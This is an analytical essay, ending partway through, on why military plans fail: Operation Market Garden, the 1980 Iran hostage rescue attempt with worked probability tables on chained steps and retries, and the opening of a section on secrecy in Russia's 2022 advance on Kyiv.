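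Dutch officers knew this route well. *The Battle of Arnhem* (Leslie C., 2019), a CIA officer's review of Antony Beevor's history of the battle, repeats Beevor's account of the Dutch staff college exams. One of the main questions was about this ground, and any candidate who proposed to advance from Nijmegen straight up the road to Arnhem failed. Prince Bernhard, the Dutch commander-in-chief, warned Montgomery that tanks could not leave the raised road, but Montgomery would not listen, and the planners did not consult the prince's staff.

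Horrocks may have been less confident than he sounded. After the briefing he privately asked an American liaison officer how many days' rations the paratroopers would carry and how long they could hold out.

### The first four days

On 17 September about 20,000 men landed within an hour and twenty minutes, nearly all of them in the right places. The drops in Normandy had been scattered, and the officers had never seen one go this well. The planners had been prepared to lose up to 30 per cent of the transport aircraft and gliders, but lost 2.8 per cent.

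The next chapter of the official history, *Invasion From the Sky*, describes the fighting on the ground. The 101st Airborne took its bridges at Veghel and St Oedenrode on the first afternoon. At Zon (now Son), north of Eindhoven, two battalions spent two hours clearing houses, apparently because they thought a third had already reached the canal bridge. All three were within fifty yards of the bridge when the Germans blew it up. XXX Corps attacked an hour after the first parachutists jumped. It met five German battalions, including two SS battalions that its intelligence staff had missed, and stopped for the night six miles short of Eindhoven.

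At Grave, one planeload of sixteen men got the signal to jump slightly late, and their lieutenant waited a few more seconds because he saw buildings below. As a result, they landed about 700 yards from the southern end of the Maas bridge. They advanced along the ditches, knocked out an anti-aircraft gun and cut every wire they could see. The rest of their battalion came from the north, and the battalion held the bridge within three hours. At Nijmegen, the 82nd Airborne did not move on the Waal bridge until about eight in the evening, and SS troops stopped it in the city.

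The British at Arnhem needed four hours to assemble and approach the bridge. Only one brigade could go, because the other troops in the first flight had to guard the landing zones for later flights. Two of its three battalions ran into the 9th SS Panzer Division. The third, under Lieutenant Colonel John Frost, took a minor road by the river and seized the north end of the bridge at half past eight. Counts of the force that gathered there range from about 500 to 750 men. Frost tried twice that night to take the south end and failed.

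The Guards Armoured Division, leading XXX Corps, reached Eindhoven at about 7 p.m. on 18 September. Its engineers, whom the Americans had warned by radio, built a new bridge at Zon overnight, and the tanks crossed at 6:45 a.m. on the 19th. By then XXX Corps was at least 33 hours behind schedule. By Horrocks's arithmetic, nearly 4,000 vehicles should have passed while the column waited for the bridge.

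The tanks entered Nijmegen later on the 19th. According to TracesOfWar's *Operation Market Garden*, British and American troops attacked the road and railway bridges almost immediately. This attack failed too. The Americans then decided to cross the Waal in boats before dawn on the 20th and attack the far end of the bridges. The boats were further back on the crowded road, and Lippman describes how the crossing slipped to eight o'clock, then to eleven, then to the afternoon. The Americans crossed under fire, with heavy losses, and the Allies captured the road bridge intact. RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden* puts the first tank crossings at a quarter past eight that evening. The tanks then halted for the night, which infuriated the Americans.

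At the end of 20 September, Horrocks's own deadline for reaching Arnhem, his leading tanks were still about nine miles away. Frost's men had held their end of the bridge for three days, but they lost it by the next morning.

### Stalemate on the Lower Rhine

Bad weather had meanwhile disrupted the later flights. Fog in England delayed the second flight until the afternoon of 18 September. On the 19th most of the Polish brigade could not take off, and the Germans captured nearly all the supplies meant for Arnhem. The Poles jumped on the 21st at Driel, on the south bank of the river. That afternoon the Germans stopped the Guards on the road between Nijmegen and Arnhem, the stretch in the Dutch exam question. Troops of XXX Corps reached Driel by another route on the 22nd, but their attempts to cross the river and relieve the division failed.

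The Germans also kept attacking the corridor behind the advancing corps. On the evening of 24 September, a German battalion cut the road near the hamlet of Koevering. Troops attacked the battalion from both sides the next day but did not clear the road, according to Able Company 502 PIR's *Operation Market-Garden*, on a website about a unit of the 101st Airborne. The Germans withdrew that night and left mines behind. Traffic did not move again until well into the 26th, so a single battalion had closed the corps' only road for about a day and a half.

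### An improvised defence

The Allies achieved complete surprise on 17 September. German staffs had expected an airborne attack, but further east or in the north of the Netherlands. Field Marshal Walter Model, who commanded the German army group in the area, had to flee his headquarters in a hotel about two miles from the British landing zones. Yet by evening he had divided the corridor into three sectors, one for each Allied division, and assigned a commander to each.

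The Germans had help from a captured document. General Kurt Student, who led the German paratroops near Eindhoven, recalled that the Allied operation order, carried by someone in a crashed American glider, was on his desk within two hours. American records do not confirm this. But the German recovery had begun well before. On 4 September General Kurt Chill, who had orders to take the remnants of three divisions back to Germany, stopped on his own initiative at the Albert Canal in Belgium. He collected stragglers from the army, navy and air force, and by nightfall he had a defence that could turn back the first British probes. His decision was a good example of mission command, as were the actions of Wilhelm Bittrich, who commanded the two SS panzer divisions near Arnhem and said later that Field Marshal Model's orders on 17 September only confirmed what he had already done.

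Bittrich thought that if he stopped the Allies at Nijmegen, he could defeat the British at Arnhem separately. Frost's men were blocking the Arnhem bridge, so German troops travelled to Nijmegen by ferry (Battle of Arnhem, *September 19*).

Many of the other defenders were poor soldiers. Model had to use rear-area units, air force trainees and battalions of men with ear or stomach complaints. One division had left most of its ammunition behind when it escaped across the Scheldt estuary, and the Americans captured more than 1,400 men in fighting around the village of Best. But the defenders only had to hold one bridge or block one road for a day. On 19 September a panzer brigade that Model had diverted on its way to Aachen nearly recaptured the crossing at Zon. General Maxwell Taylor, commander of the 101st, arrived with part of a battalion and a single anti-tank gun just in time to save it.

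### The warnings about the panzer divisions

The best-known charge against the planners is that they ignored two SS panzer divisions near Arnhem. By 10 September, British intelligence had Dutch reports that battered panzer units were refitting in the Netherlands. A few days later, SHAEF identified them as the 9th SS Panzer Division and presumably the 10th. Brian Urquhart, an intelligence officer with the British airborne forces, collected evidence, including aerial photographs, and urged his superiors to reconsider the plan, but they sent him on medical leave. The New York Review of Books argues that the photographs were redundant because decrypted German messages had already shown that the divisions were close.

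Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, took the news seriously enough to go to Montgomery and propose either dropping the equivalent of a second division at Arnhem or moving one of the American divisions there. By Smith's account, Montgomery "ridiculed the idea" and waved his objections aside. Smith told this story after the war, when it reflected well on him, but SHAEF's intelligence summaries had listed the German divisions before the battle.

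The planners knew about the panzer divisions and judged them to be weak, and the divisions did have few tanks. *In Defense of Operation Market Garden*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who writes as secretaryrofdefenserock, gives the 9th SS two working Panther tanks and the 10th between five and fourteen Panzer IVs. But even a weak division had experienced officers, infantry, armoured cars and guns, and paratroopers had few weapons that could stop armour. Leslie C. reports that Beevor argues the two divisions served as a nucleus for less experienced units, and that most of the tanks the Allies met came from Germany during the battle. The planners were roughly right about how many tanks were near Arnhem, but they underestimated how fast the Germans could build a defence around them.

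Allied planners could also have foreseen how well the Germans would recover from defeat, because they had some evidence of it. On 11 September the 82nd Airborne's intelligence staff described a captured document that showed remarkable German control over the regrouping of beaten units, and noted that the new battle groups seemed to fight as well as ever. British airborne headquarters nonetheless expected that the Germans could not gather enough troops to stop XXX Corps once it broke the front line.

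Smith's advice to send a second division to Arnhem might not have saved the operation. Aircraft were short, so the planes would have had to come from the Americans further south, who already had too few men for all their bridges.

The warnings did affect the American part of the plan, although the 82nd Airborne wrongly believed that the armour was gathering in the Reichswald, a forest just across the German border from Nijmegen. Its patrols looked there on the first day and found no tanks, but fear of a counter-attack from the forest had already shaped the division's priorities.

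Model ordered the panzer divisions to Arnhem on 3 September, a week before Eisenhower approved the operation. Oreste Pinto, a Dutch counter-intelligence officer, later claimed that they were there because a traitor had betrayed the plan, but he could not support his story when a Dutch parliamentary commission questioned him under oath.

### Would two weeks have made a difference?

*Operation MARKET-GARDEN* concludes that if the Allies had attacked two weeks earlier, they would have found the Germans in much the condition they had predicted. Until Student arrived on 4 September, the German defence on the Dutch border had no cohesion. His front then consisted of one full-strength but inexperienced division spread over fifty miles.

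The observation is probably correct, but the counterfactual test rules it out as an explanation of the defeat. On 3 September, two weeks before the operation began, the British were just entering Brussels. They did not cross the Albert Canal until 6 September, and the start line for Garden was about twenty miles beyond it. They also had no plan and, by Montgomery's own account, no supplies for one. Better execution could not have made the same operation possible on 3 September.

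A more realistic alternative was for the British to push north from Antwerp in the first days of September. Their capture of the city had trapped the German Fifteenth Army against the coast. A push north would have cut off its escape and opened the sea approaches, without which the port was useless. The German commander on that front expected this move, but Montgomery turned north-east towards the Rhine. The Germans ferried most of the Fifteenth Army across the Scheldt, and one of its divisions was moving past Tilburg, seventeen miles from Eindhoven, when the paratroopers landed.

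In one respect the Allies may have attacked too early. On 9 September Model had ordered the 10th SS to move on into Germany and the 9th SS to prepare to leave for Aachen. Only small parts of either had gone by the 17th, so if the Allies had landed later, they might have found Arnhem almost empty of SS troops. But the rest of the German front was growing stronger every day. The Allies were partly unlucky that the panzer divisions were still there, although they knew about them before taking off.

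### The radios

Many accounts blame the radios for the disaster at Arnhem, a claim Bennett (2007) examines in *Airborne Communications in Operation Market Garden*. The 1st Airborne Division relied on the No. 22 set, which had a range of six miles, to reach Browning's headquarters near Nijmegen, fifteen miles away. The sets that linked brigades to battalions reached only three miles, and trees, buildings and iron in the sandy soil weakened the signals. By half past nine on the first evening, communications within the division had broken down completely. Browning heard almost nothing from Arnhem until the morning of 20 September.

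These radio failures were real, but Lewis Golden, the adjutant of the division's signals unit, argued in a 1984 book that they were not a principal cause of the defeat. Bennett agrees. Even if every radio had worked perfectly, the division would have had the same troops, the same distance to cover to the bridge, and the same Germans in the way. How much better communications would have helped therefore depends on which decisions they would have changed.

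The important decision on the first night was whether the other two battalions should follow Frost, and their commanders received enough information to make it. Frost reached the 1st Battalion by radio and asked for reinforcements, and its commander gave up his own route and turned towards the bridge. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, the brigade commander, was with the 3rd Battalion. At about half past nine, just before contact failed, he learned that Frost was on the bridge, which was intact, and that Frost's route had recently been clear. Lathbury did not switch to that route, and the 3rd Battalion halted until half past four in the morning. By the time it moved, the Germans were closing the gap. Bennett judges that once the German line had hardened on 18 September, no communications could have made it possible to relieve Frost.

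The division also found other ways to communicate. On the morning of the 18th, the artillery's own radio link reached Frost's position, giving him artillery support and contact with headquarters. Dutch resistance members used the local electricity company's telephones. At 10.40 that morning, the 82nd Airborne recorded their report that the Germans were "winning over British at Arnhem."

Better radios might have changed one decision. On the afternoon of 18 September, General James Gavin of the 82nd proposed to attack the Nijmegen bridge that night with fresh troops. Browning approved, then changed his mind and told Gavin to hold the high ground. Browning had only the one brief message about Arnhem. With a full report on Frost's position, he might have let Gavin try. But a night attack by paratroopers alone would probably have failed too. SS troops had been in Nijmegen for nearly a day, and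 an Allied attack with tanks failed there on the 19th.

Bad communications did cost lives. The division's commander, Major General Roy Urquhart, could not tell England that the Germans had overrun his supply zones, so aircraft dropped food and ammunition to the enemy. Companies attacked along streets where others had just failed. Bennett also attributes the loss of one battalion on 19 September mainly to an order that never arrived. He corrects Golden on air support, pointing out that requests had to pass through a chain of headquarters and could easily arrive too late.

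Even the radio failure was largely a failure of planning, and signals officers had foreseen much of it. In 1943 Major Anthony Deane-Drummond complained about the short range of the battalion sets. He was told that no airborne division would ever hold an area more than three miles across, which was exactly the sets' range. The plan for Arnhem then put the landing zones six to eight miles from the bridge.

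### The bridge at Nijmegen

The strongest argument that execution was to blame concerns Nijmegen. Gavin recalled telling Colonel Roy Lindquist, one of his regimental commanders, to send a battalion to the Waal bridge "without delay after landing." Lindquist recalled that he was to secure his part of the high ground first. The battalion therefore spent the afternoon taking up a defensive position outside the city. It sent a patrol ahead, but the patrol's radio did not work. Towards evening, Gavin ordered an immediate advance, but one of the two companies got lost.

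During the afternoon, the Germans in Nijmegen had mostly low-quality troops, and Dutch civilians reported only eighteen guards on the bridge. The first SS reinforcements arrived as the Americans reached the city centre. A battalion sent straight to the bridge would have had a good chance of taking it. XXX Corps could then have crossed the Waal on 19 September, while Frost still held the north end of the Arnhem bridge, instead of late on the 20th. This change requires no extra aircraft, men or radios, so it passes the counterfactual test.

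Even so, the misunderstanding had causes in the plan. Browning had ordered Gavin not to attempt the Nijmegen bridge until he had taken everything else and held the high ground. Gavin did not decide to risk one battalion on the bridge until two days before take-off. He had three infantry regiments for the first two days, because the aircraft could carry no more. With these he had to defend several bridges and a ridge eight miles long. On 18 September the Germans overran the fields where his gliders were due to land. The battalion that had fought in Nijmegen had to march eight miles to clear the fields, and it chased off the last gun crews as the gliders came in. If there had been enough aircraft to land the whole division at once, Gavin would not have needed to choose between the bridge and the fields.

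It is also uncertain what the tanks would have met beyond Nijmegen. German troops were already crossing the river to the east, and the Guards would have had to advance up the same raised road where the Germans stopped them on the 21st. An earlier crossing might well have saved Frost's battalion and given the Allies the Arnhem bridge, but they would still have been far from the IJsselmeer and even farther from the Ruhr.

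### Six objectives out of seven

*In Defense of Operation Market Garden* calls the plan bold and strategically sound. One of its main arguments is that the operation achieved six of its seven principal objectives, a rate that would be remarkable in almost any other military context.

The corridor crossed eight rivers and canals, and the Allies needed a way over each of them. The table shows what happened.

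| Crossing | Outcome | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelmina Canal, at Zon | Germans blew up the bridge on 17 September | Engineers built a new one by the morning of the 19th |
| Dommel, at St Oedenrode | 101st took the bridge on the 17th | A second bridge there, also taken |
| Willems Canal and Aa, at Veghel | 101st took the bridges on the 17th | Railway bridges nearby, also taken |
| Maas, at Grave | 82nd took the bridge on the 17th | None; Germans blew up a railway bridge near Mook |
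| Maas–Waal Canal | 82nd took the Heumen bridge on the 17th; Germans blew up two others and damaged a fourth | One of the four was enough |
| Waal, at Nijmegen | Allies took the road bridge on the 20th | A railway bridge, which nobody attacked for the first two days |
| Lower Rhine, at Arnhem | Frost held only the north end, until about the 21st | Germans blew up the railway bridge; the British lost a ferry at Heveadorp |

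The first six crossings in the Netherlands mattered mainly because they led to Arnhem, and without Arnhem the Allies achieved neither of their two main objectives. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of the operation, because it suits cases where each objective is worth something on its own. If an army sets out to relieve seven besieged towns and reaches six, for example, the people in those six are safe. Because Market Garden needed every crossing, the whole plan was also much less likely to succeed than any single part of it. The same was true of the American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980.

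The operation did better where the Allies could use another bridge or quickly replace a lost one. The Germans destroyed or damaged three of the four bridges over the Maas–Waal Canal, but the fourth was enough for the advance to continue. At Zon, engineers replaced the bridge at the cost of a night's delay. The plan broke down at the Waal and the Lower Rhine, which were hundreds of yards wide and too wide to bridge overnight.

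The ground the Allies gained had some value. They freed Eindhoven and Nijmegen. Montgomery hoped to attack the Ruhr from Nijmegen in October, but he soon decided he lacked the strength. The long salient also needed defenders. The Americans had expected to release at least one of their airborne divisions after as little as 48 hours, but the 101st did not begin to leave until 25 November, and it lost another 1,682 men after the airborne phase ended.

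The Dutch in the occupied west suffered far more from the failure. Their railway workers had gone on strike to help the Allies, and the Germans cut off food shipments in reprisal. Between 18,000 and 22,000 people died in the famine that winter.

### A bad plan or a reasonable gamble

The 2026 essay is a charitable defense of Montgomery. It argues that a bridgehead over the Rhine in September might have shortened the war by months, that the Germans were in disarray, and that reports about the panzer divisions were ambiguous. In its account, flak and soft ground left only bad choices of landing zone, and XXX Corps moved as fast as anyone could on a raised road with enemies on both sides. The essay attributes the failure to events that no commander could have fully anticipated, and the operation's poor reputation partly to American writers with little sympathy for British generals.

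Beevor calls Market Garden "a very bad plan right from the start and right from the top." He criticises historians who list everything that went wrong and say "if only", because they overlook the flaws in the plan itself.

Hindsight bias is a reason for caution about Beevor's verdict, but before 17 September the planners already knew about most of the problems the essay offers as excuses. They had maps of the road and reports of the flak, and they knew how few aircraft they had. Montgomery had complained about his supplies on 11 September, and the essay concedes that the Allies lacked the concentrated supplies needed to exploit a breakthrough. If XXX Corps could not have gone any faster, its timetable was impossible, which is a flaw in the plan. Likewise, if every available landing zone was bad, the plan gave the British poor odds of taking the Arnhem bridge in strength.

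Brice (2024), writing for the RAF Museum, names two requirements that Montgomery could not control: weak German resistance and good weather. The weather was ideal on the first day but poor for much of the rest of the operation, as could be expected in late September. A commander can reasonably bet on one of these conditions, but Montgomery needed both for several days in a row, along with a crossing at every river and a clear road behind the advance.

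Market Garden was therefore unsound when judged by its margin for error, though it came closer to its last bridge than a hopeless plan would have. Better execution at Nijmegen might have secured the Arnhem bridge. But to reach the Ruhr, the Allies would still have had to supply an army through a corridor that one German battalion could close, and Eisenhower had promised emergency supplies only until about 1 October.

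## How small failures add up: the Iran rescue attempt of 1980

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the odds fall in a plan like Market Garden, which needed a crossing at every river. Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed. Each has probability p of succeeding, and the steps are independent, which means that the result of one does not change the odds of another. Then:

chance that the plan succeeds = pⁿ

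If a plan needs twenty independent steps to succeed and each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the plan fails almost two times in three.

The odds are far better if people can notice a failed step and try it once more with the same chance of success. A step then stops the plan only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time:

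chance with one retry per step = (1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ = 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The table compares this with other ways of improving the same plan.

| Twenty-step plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Steps at 95%, no retries | 36% |
| Steps at 98%, no retries | 67% |
| Steps at 99%, no retries | 82% |
| Steps at 95%, one spare attempt for the whole plan | 72% |
| Steps at 95%, two spare attempts for the whole plan | 91% |
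| Steps at 95%, one retry per step, but half of all failures go unnoticed | 59% |
| Steps at 95%, one retry per step, every failure noticed | 95% |

For the whole chain to succeed 95 per cent of the time without retries, each step could fail only once in 400 attempts instead of once in 20. Even one retry, used at whichever step fails first, helps more than raising every step's success rate from 95 to 98 per cent. Being able to recover from a failure therefore matters more than making each step slightly more reliable. The same holds for other long chains of actions, such as those an AI agent takes on a computer.

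Retrying a failed step requires time, spares and the knowledge that the step has failed. The American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980 ran short of all three.

### Eagle Claw

Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Over the next five and a half months, a task force under Major General James Vaught planned and trained for a rescue, code-named Eagle Claw. The main account of what went wrong is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). It is the public version of a review by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, a former head of the U.S. Navy.

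*Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere, 1992) describes a rescue plan that would take two nights. On the first night, helicopters from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* would fly to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert, where C-130 transport planes would bring their fuel and the rescue force. The helicopters would then take the force to a hiding place nearer Tehran. On the second night, the rescuers would drive into the city in trucks and storm the embassy. The helicopters would then fly everyone to an abandoned airfield, where larger planes would be waiting.

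Each stage depended on the one before, but the planners allowed for some losses. In mid-January they planned for seven helicopters at launch, six at Desert One and five at the hiding place, with an eighth aboard the carrier. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, President Jimmy Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, agreed on 16 April to raise the number for the mission from seven to eight. They added no more because a larger force might have given the operation away.

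Eight helicopters took off on the evening of 24 April for a low flight of nearly 600 nautical miles. Six reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, and only five were fit to continue. Vaught had set a firm minimum of six, so he called off the mission, and Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter making room for another to refuel hit a C-130. The fire killed eight men. The survivors left in the other C-130s and abandoned the remaining helicopters.

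### Three lost helicopters

Helicopter 6 dropped out first. About two hours into the flight, its crew received a warning that a rotor blade might be failing. They landed, confirmed the warning on the blade and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedure required. The blade's main spar contained pressurized nitrogen, and the warning meant that some might have escaped. A crack can cause this, but so can a leaky valve or seal. The review group found that this type of helicopter had flown more than 38,000 hours without a cracked spar. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that a cracked spar would last about 27 hours at 120 knots, roughly the speed of the flight. The helicopter could probably have reached Desert One.

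Helicopter 5 lost essential flight instruments about four hours out, while flying through thick dust, and its pilot turned back. He was 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One, where the weather was good. The crew of the leading C-130 knew this, but nobody told him. He said afterwards that he would probably have gone on if he had known.

Helicopter 2 developed a hydraulic leak, and its crew flew on, hoping to repair it at Desert One. By the time they arrived, a pump had failed. They had no spare, and even with one, they would not have had enough time that night to make the repair.

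So only helicopter 2 needed a part and time to install it. The crews of helicopters 5 and 6 lacked information that others on their side already had. If both helicopters had continued, Vaught could have had seven usable helicopters at Desert One.

### Eight helicopters or eleven

The basic model needs one change here, because the task force could lose any two of its eight helicopters and still go on. If each helicopter has probability p of arriving fit, and the helicopters are independent, then:

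chance of at least six out of eight = p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p) + 28p⁶(1 − p)²

The three terms cover losing no helicopters, one or two. There are eight ways to lose one and 28 ways to lose two. The next table also gives the result for larger forces. The figures for 75 per cent match those in *Applied Probability and Simulation to Understand Risk in Operation Eagle Claw* (2012), a set of briefing slides.

| Helicopters launched | Chance of six or more at 90% reliability | Chance of six or more at 75% reliability |
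|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 68% |
| 9 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99% | 92% |
| 11 | over 99% | 97% |
| 12 | over 99% | 99% |

The slides use the mission to show the danger of planning by averages, as does Sam Savage, who promotes the use of probability in military planning. In Savage's version, the planners knew that each helicopter was 75 per cent dependable, calculated that 75 per cent of eight is six, and so sent eight. Neither Savage nor the slides give a source for the 75 per cent. The story is a good warning against averages, but it does not fit the evidence. According to the review group, the planners relied on the judgement of experienced helicopter pilots and on a risk analysis that used eighteen months of data from the whole fleet and seemed to show that eight was an acceptable risk.

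Holloway's officers nevertheless thought eight helicopters were too few. They estimated that an unconstrained planner would have asked for at least ten under the task force's rules, eleven in the most likely case and up to twelve on peacetime data. The main argument against more helicopters was secrecy. The *Nimitz* had room for a few more, and Desert One had enough fuel for at least ten if the planners accepted a smaller reserve.

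The planners had also used up some of their margin for error. The rescue force began at about 80 people, with a requirement for four helicopters. That requirement rose to six, then seven, then eight as the force grew and warmer weather reduced how much each helicopter could lift. A larger force improved the odds at the embassy but used lift capacity that could have been kept in reserve. The review group would have set a limit in January on the size of the force.

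### The dust cloud

The calculation assumes that helicopters fail independently, as they would if each had its own worn part, but dust can affect them all at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or weakens several components together. Spares of the same kind then give much less protection than calculated.

Suppose each helicopter is 90 per cent reliable on a clear night, but on one night in ten dust stops them all. Averaged over all nights, each helicopter gets through 81 per cent of the time. A planner who knew only this average, and assumed the helicopters failed independently, would calculate that a force of twelve had a 99.7 per cent chance of getting six through. The real chance is 90 per cent, and it would be no higher with fifty helicopters.

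The dust was passable, since six crews flew through it. It lay in two areas along about 200 nautical miles of the route, and the second was larger and denser. The dust slowed the whole formation, broke it up and made helicopter 5's instrument failure much more dangerous. Even with six working helicopters, the late arrival might have forced Vaught to call off the next stage, because too little darkness remained.

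Radio silence made the crews' problems worse. The pilots had trained to treat silence as a sign that all was well and that they should continue, so they could not tell when another crew was in trouble. When the flight leader turned out of the first cloud and landed, he did not know whether the others had continued or turned back. He called Vaught on a special radio and received orders to continue, but the other helicopters could not hear the exchange. Helicopter 5's pilot turned back without knowing that the mission might depend on his arrival, and the leader did not know that he had done so. The review group concluded that the *Nimitz* could have sent the crews everything they needed to know over secure channels, with little risk of discovery.

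The dust should not have been a surprise either. The task force's weather team had a table from a 1970 intelligence survey of how often suspended dust occurred, by place and month, but the helicopter pilots said nobody had warned them. To protect the secret, the pilots were kept from direct contact with the forecasters and got their weather information through an intelligence officer, so they could not question the forecasters. Valliere notes that the fine Iranian dust can hang in the air for hours, often a hundred miles from the storm that raised it, while the dust the crews knew from the American desert settled once the wind dropped. He writes that the C-130 crews had been told about it, but according to Holloway's report they had not.

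More helicopters would have only partly addressed this danger. A C-130 could have flown ahead to check the weather without requiring extra aircraft, fuel or crews. C-130s could also have guided the helicopters, since they had navigators and better equipment and crossed the Iranian coast near them at about the same time. The planners expected clear skies, so they thought guides were an unnecessary complication. The review group thought that guides would most likely have brought helicopter 5 to Desert One. William Odom, a military officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, criticized the decision more harshly in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a 1980 memorandum to Brzezinski. He pointed out that C-130s had guided the helicopters in the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, and he called the lack of such guides in Eagle Claw "wholly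 inexcusable."

### Rehearsal and command

The task force practised the parts of the plan separately but never rehearsed the whole plan. It tested the refuelling planned for Desert One on 13 and 14 April with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, there were more aircraft at the site than the crews had practised with, and the engine noise made speech and radio messages hard to hear. The commander at the site had no fixed command post. Some helicopter pilots did not know who he was and questioned the order to leave their aircraft.

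The confusion had begun during training. A senior Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopter force, but Vaught may have thought otherwise. An Air Force general directed much of the helicopter training, though his official role was to advise on Iran. To limit the number of people who knew about the mission, the planners reviewed their own work. An outside reviewer might have asked about the blade warning, since the crews had already seen it in training. Holloway's officers also found no sign that anyone had issued a complete written plan before the mission.

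The review group concluded that better control at Desert One would not have saved the mission, because there were too few helicopters. A full rehearsal might still have shown how dangerous it was to move helicopters among parked aircraft in the dark. Odom thought the group's report understated the problem. He also placed much of the blame on the Joint Chiefs and the way the services shared command.

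Little evidence supports the popular explanation that the mission failed because Carter ran it from the White House. Valliere found no participant who said that Carter had interfered, and cites an account of the 16 April briefing in which Carter told Vaught that he would not second-guess him.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula pⁿ is easy to misuse, because anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each the same odds. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, a plan with twenty steps has a 36 per cent chance and one with forty has 13 per cent, though the plan may not have changed. Plans also rarely need every step to succeed. When helicopter 6 came down, another helicopter rescued its crew, and after the collision the C-130s carried out men who should have left by helicopter.

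An opponent can make failures correlate more strongly than dust can. Soon after the first C-130 landed, the Americans stopped a bus carrying 44 people and set a fuel truck on fire. The truck's driver escaped in another vehicle. If he had raised the alarm, the flight to the hiding place, the day spent there, the drive into Tehran and the assault would all have become harder at once. Holloway's officers thought the rest of the plan could have worked, but considered any estimate of its odds largely conjecture.

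The probabilities are often guesses, and many people make them only after they know the result. The loss of three helicopters out of eight doesn't clearly favour an estimate of 75 per cent reliability over one of 90. Three losses are about six times as likely at the lower figure if losses are independent, but these may not have been, and one of the three was probably a false alarm.

Estimates from before the mission are better evidence. *Hostage Rescue*, an early Joint Task Force paper, put the chance that the team was mechanically capable of completing the mission at 60 to 70 per cent, and the chance that Iran could frustrate it at 15 to 30 per cent. If the two were independent, the overall chance of success was between 42 and 60 per cent. Confidence rose with later training, so by April the planners believed their odds were better than this.

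Such estimates can also mislead a president when they are given in words instead of numbers. Eleven days after the embassy fell, a memorandum from the CIA (1979) recommended asking the Joint Chiefs for an explicit likelihood of success. According to the memorandum, the Chiefs had given the plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, a "fair" chance. In military usage, "fair" was like a D in college, but the White House took it as encouragement.

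### Was it a sound plan?

Holloway's officers unanimously agreed that a small secret rescue was a valid idea, because in a large open attack the hostages would probably have been killed before anyone reached them. They thought the plan feasible and the decision to try it justified. They also wrote that the plan left little margin for mistakes or bad luck, and that no single action had caused the failure. They reported to the Joint Chiefs, who had approved the plan, so they had some reason to be gentle. Odom believed they had hedged to avoid naming those at fault, and that their evidence justified forced resignations "at a very high level." He accepted part of the blame himself, because he had encouraged Brzezinski to have confidence in the operation.

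Attempting the rescue was probably a reasonable gamble, but the planners accepted worse odds than they needed to. With the means they had, they could have added helicopters, sent a plane ahead and let the crews share what they knew. The crews mostly followed their procedures, so the worst communication failure resulted from the plan's design.

They also left almost no chance of a second attempt. If Vaught had learned of the dust early enough, he could have called the force back and tried again on another night. Few suitable nights remained, because by 1 May there would be only about nine and a quarter hours of darkness, and the flight needed eight, plus an hour in reserve. Once the force had landed at Desert One and stopped the bus, withdrawing was certain to reveal the operation. On 26 April Vaught received orders to prepare another rescue. He later reported in *SNOWBIRD Training and Preparation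 Program* that the new task force had to train without definitive intelligence.

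## Secrecy and preparation: the Russian advance on Kyiv, 2022

A surprise attack is safest when few people know about it, but the thousands who carry it out need to know their part in advance to do it well. Secrecy kept the Iran rescue force from rehearsing its whole plan. The Russian government faced the same problem on a much larger scale in February 2022, when it sent about 50,000 troops to seize Kyiv. Most of their units received their orders only about a day before they crossed the border.

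The main study of the campaign is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It uses captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff, much of it still secret. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and the authors call the study testimony, not scholarship. The authors also wanted the West to send Ukraine more ammunition, which gave them some reason to stress how dangerous the Russian army was.

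### A ten-day war

Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days and then occupy the country, so that it could annex it by August. According to RUSI's *Operation Z*, Moscow expected to take Kyiv within three days. Special forces and agents would kill or capture Ukraine's leaders, while helicopter troops seized Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, so that transport planes could bring in more men. Armoured columns would drive towards Kyiv down both sides of the river Dnipro.

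The FSB, Russia's security service, began planning the occupation in July 2021. Its surveys showed Ukrainians as mostly apathetic about politics and distrustful of their leaders. The planners inferred that few people would resist once the government was gone. In the autumn, Russian agents in Ukraine took short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt to meet their handlers (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023, *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*).

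The planners had encouraging precedents. *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) compares the plan to the Soviet operations in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and to the seizure of Crimea in 2014. But in Crimea the Russians had depended on their opponents' inaction. Ukraine's air defences could have fired on the eleven attack helicopters and eight transport planes that entered Ukrainian airspace during that operation. By Watling and colleagues' account, the aircraft got through only because the leaders of Ukraine's General Staff refused to give the order.

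### Who knew, and when

The Russian dates in the table come from Zabrodskyi and colleagues. The Ukrainian date comes from *On the Front Lines of Kyiv* (Areh, 2026), a study by a war correspondent who interviewed 37 people.

| Who | When they learned of the plan |
|---|---|
| FSB occupation planners | July 2021 |
| Ukraine's president, reportedly from the director of the CIA | Mid-January 2022 |
| Deputy heads of branches in Russia's General Staff | Days before the invasion |
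| Most Russian units | About 24 hours before; some only hours before |

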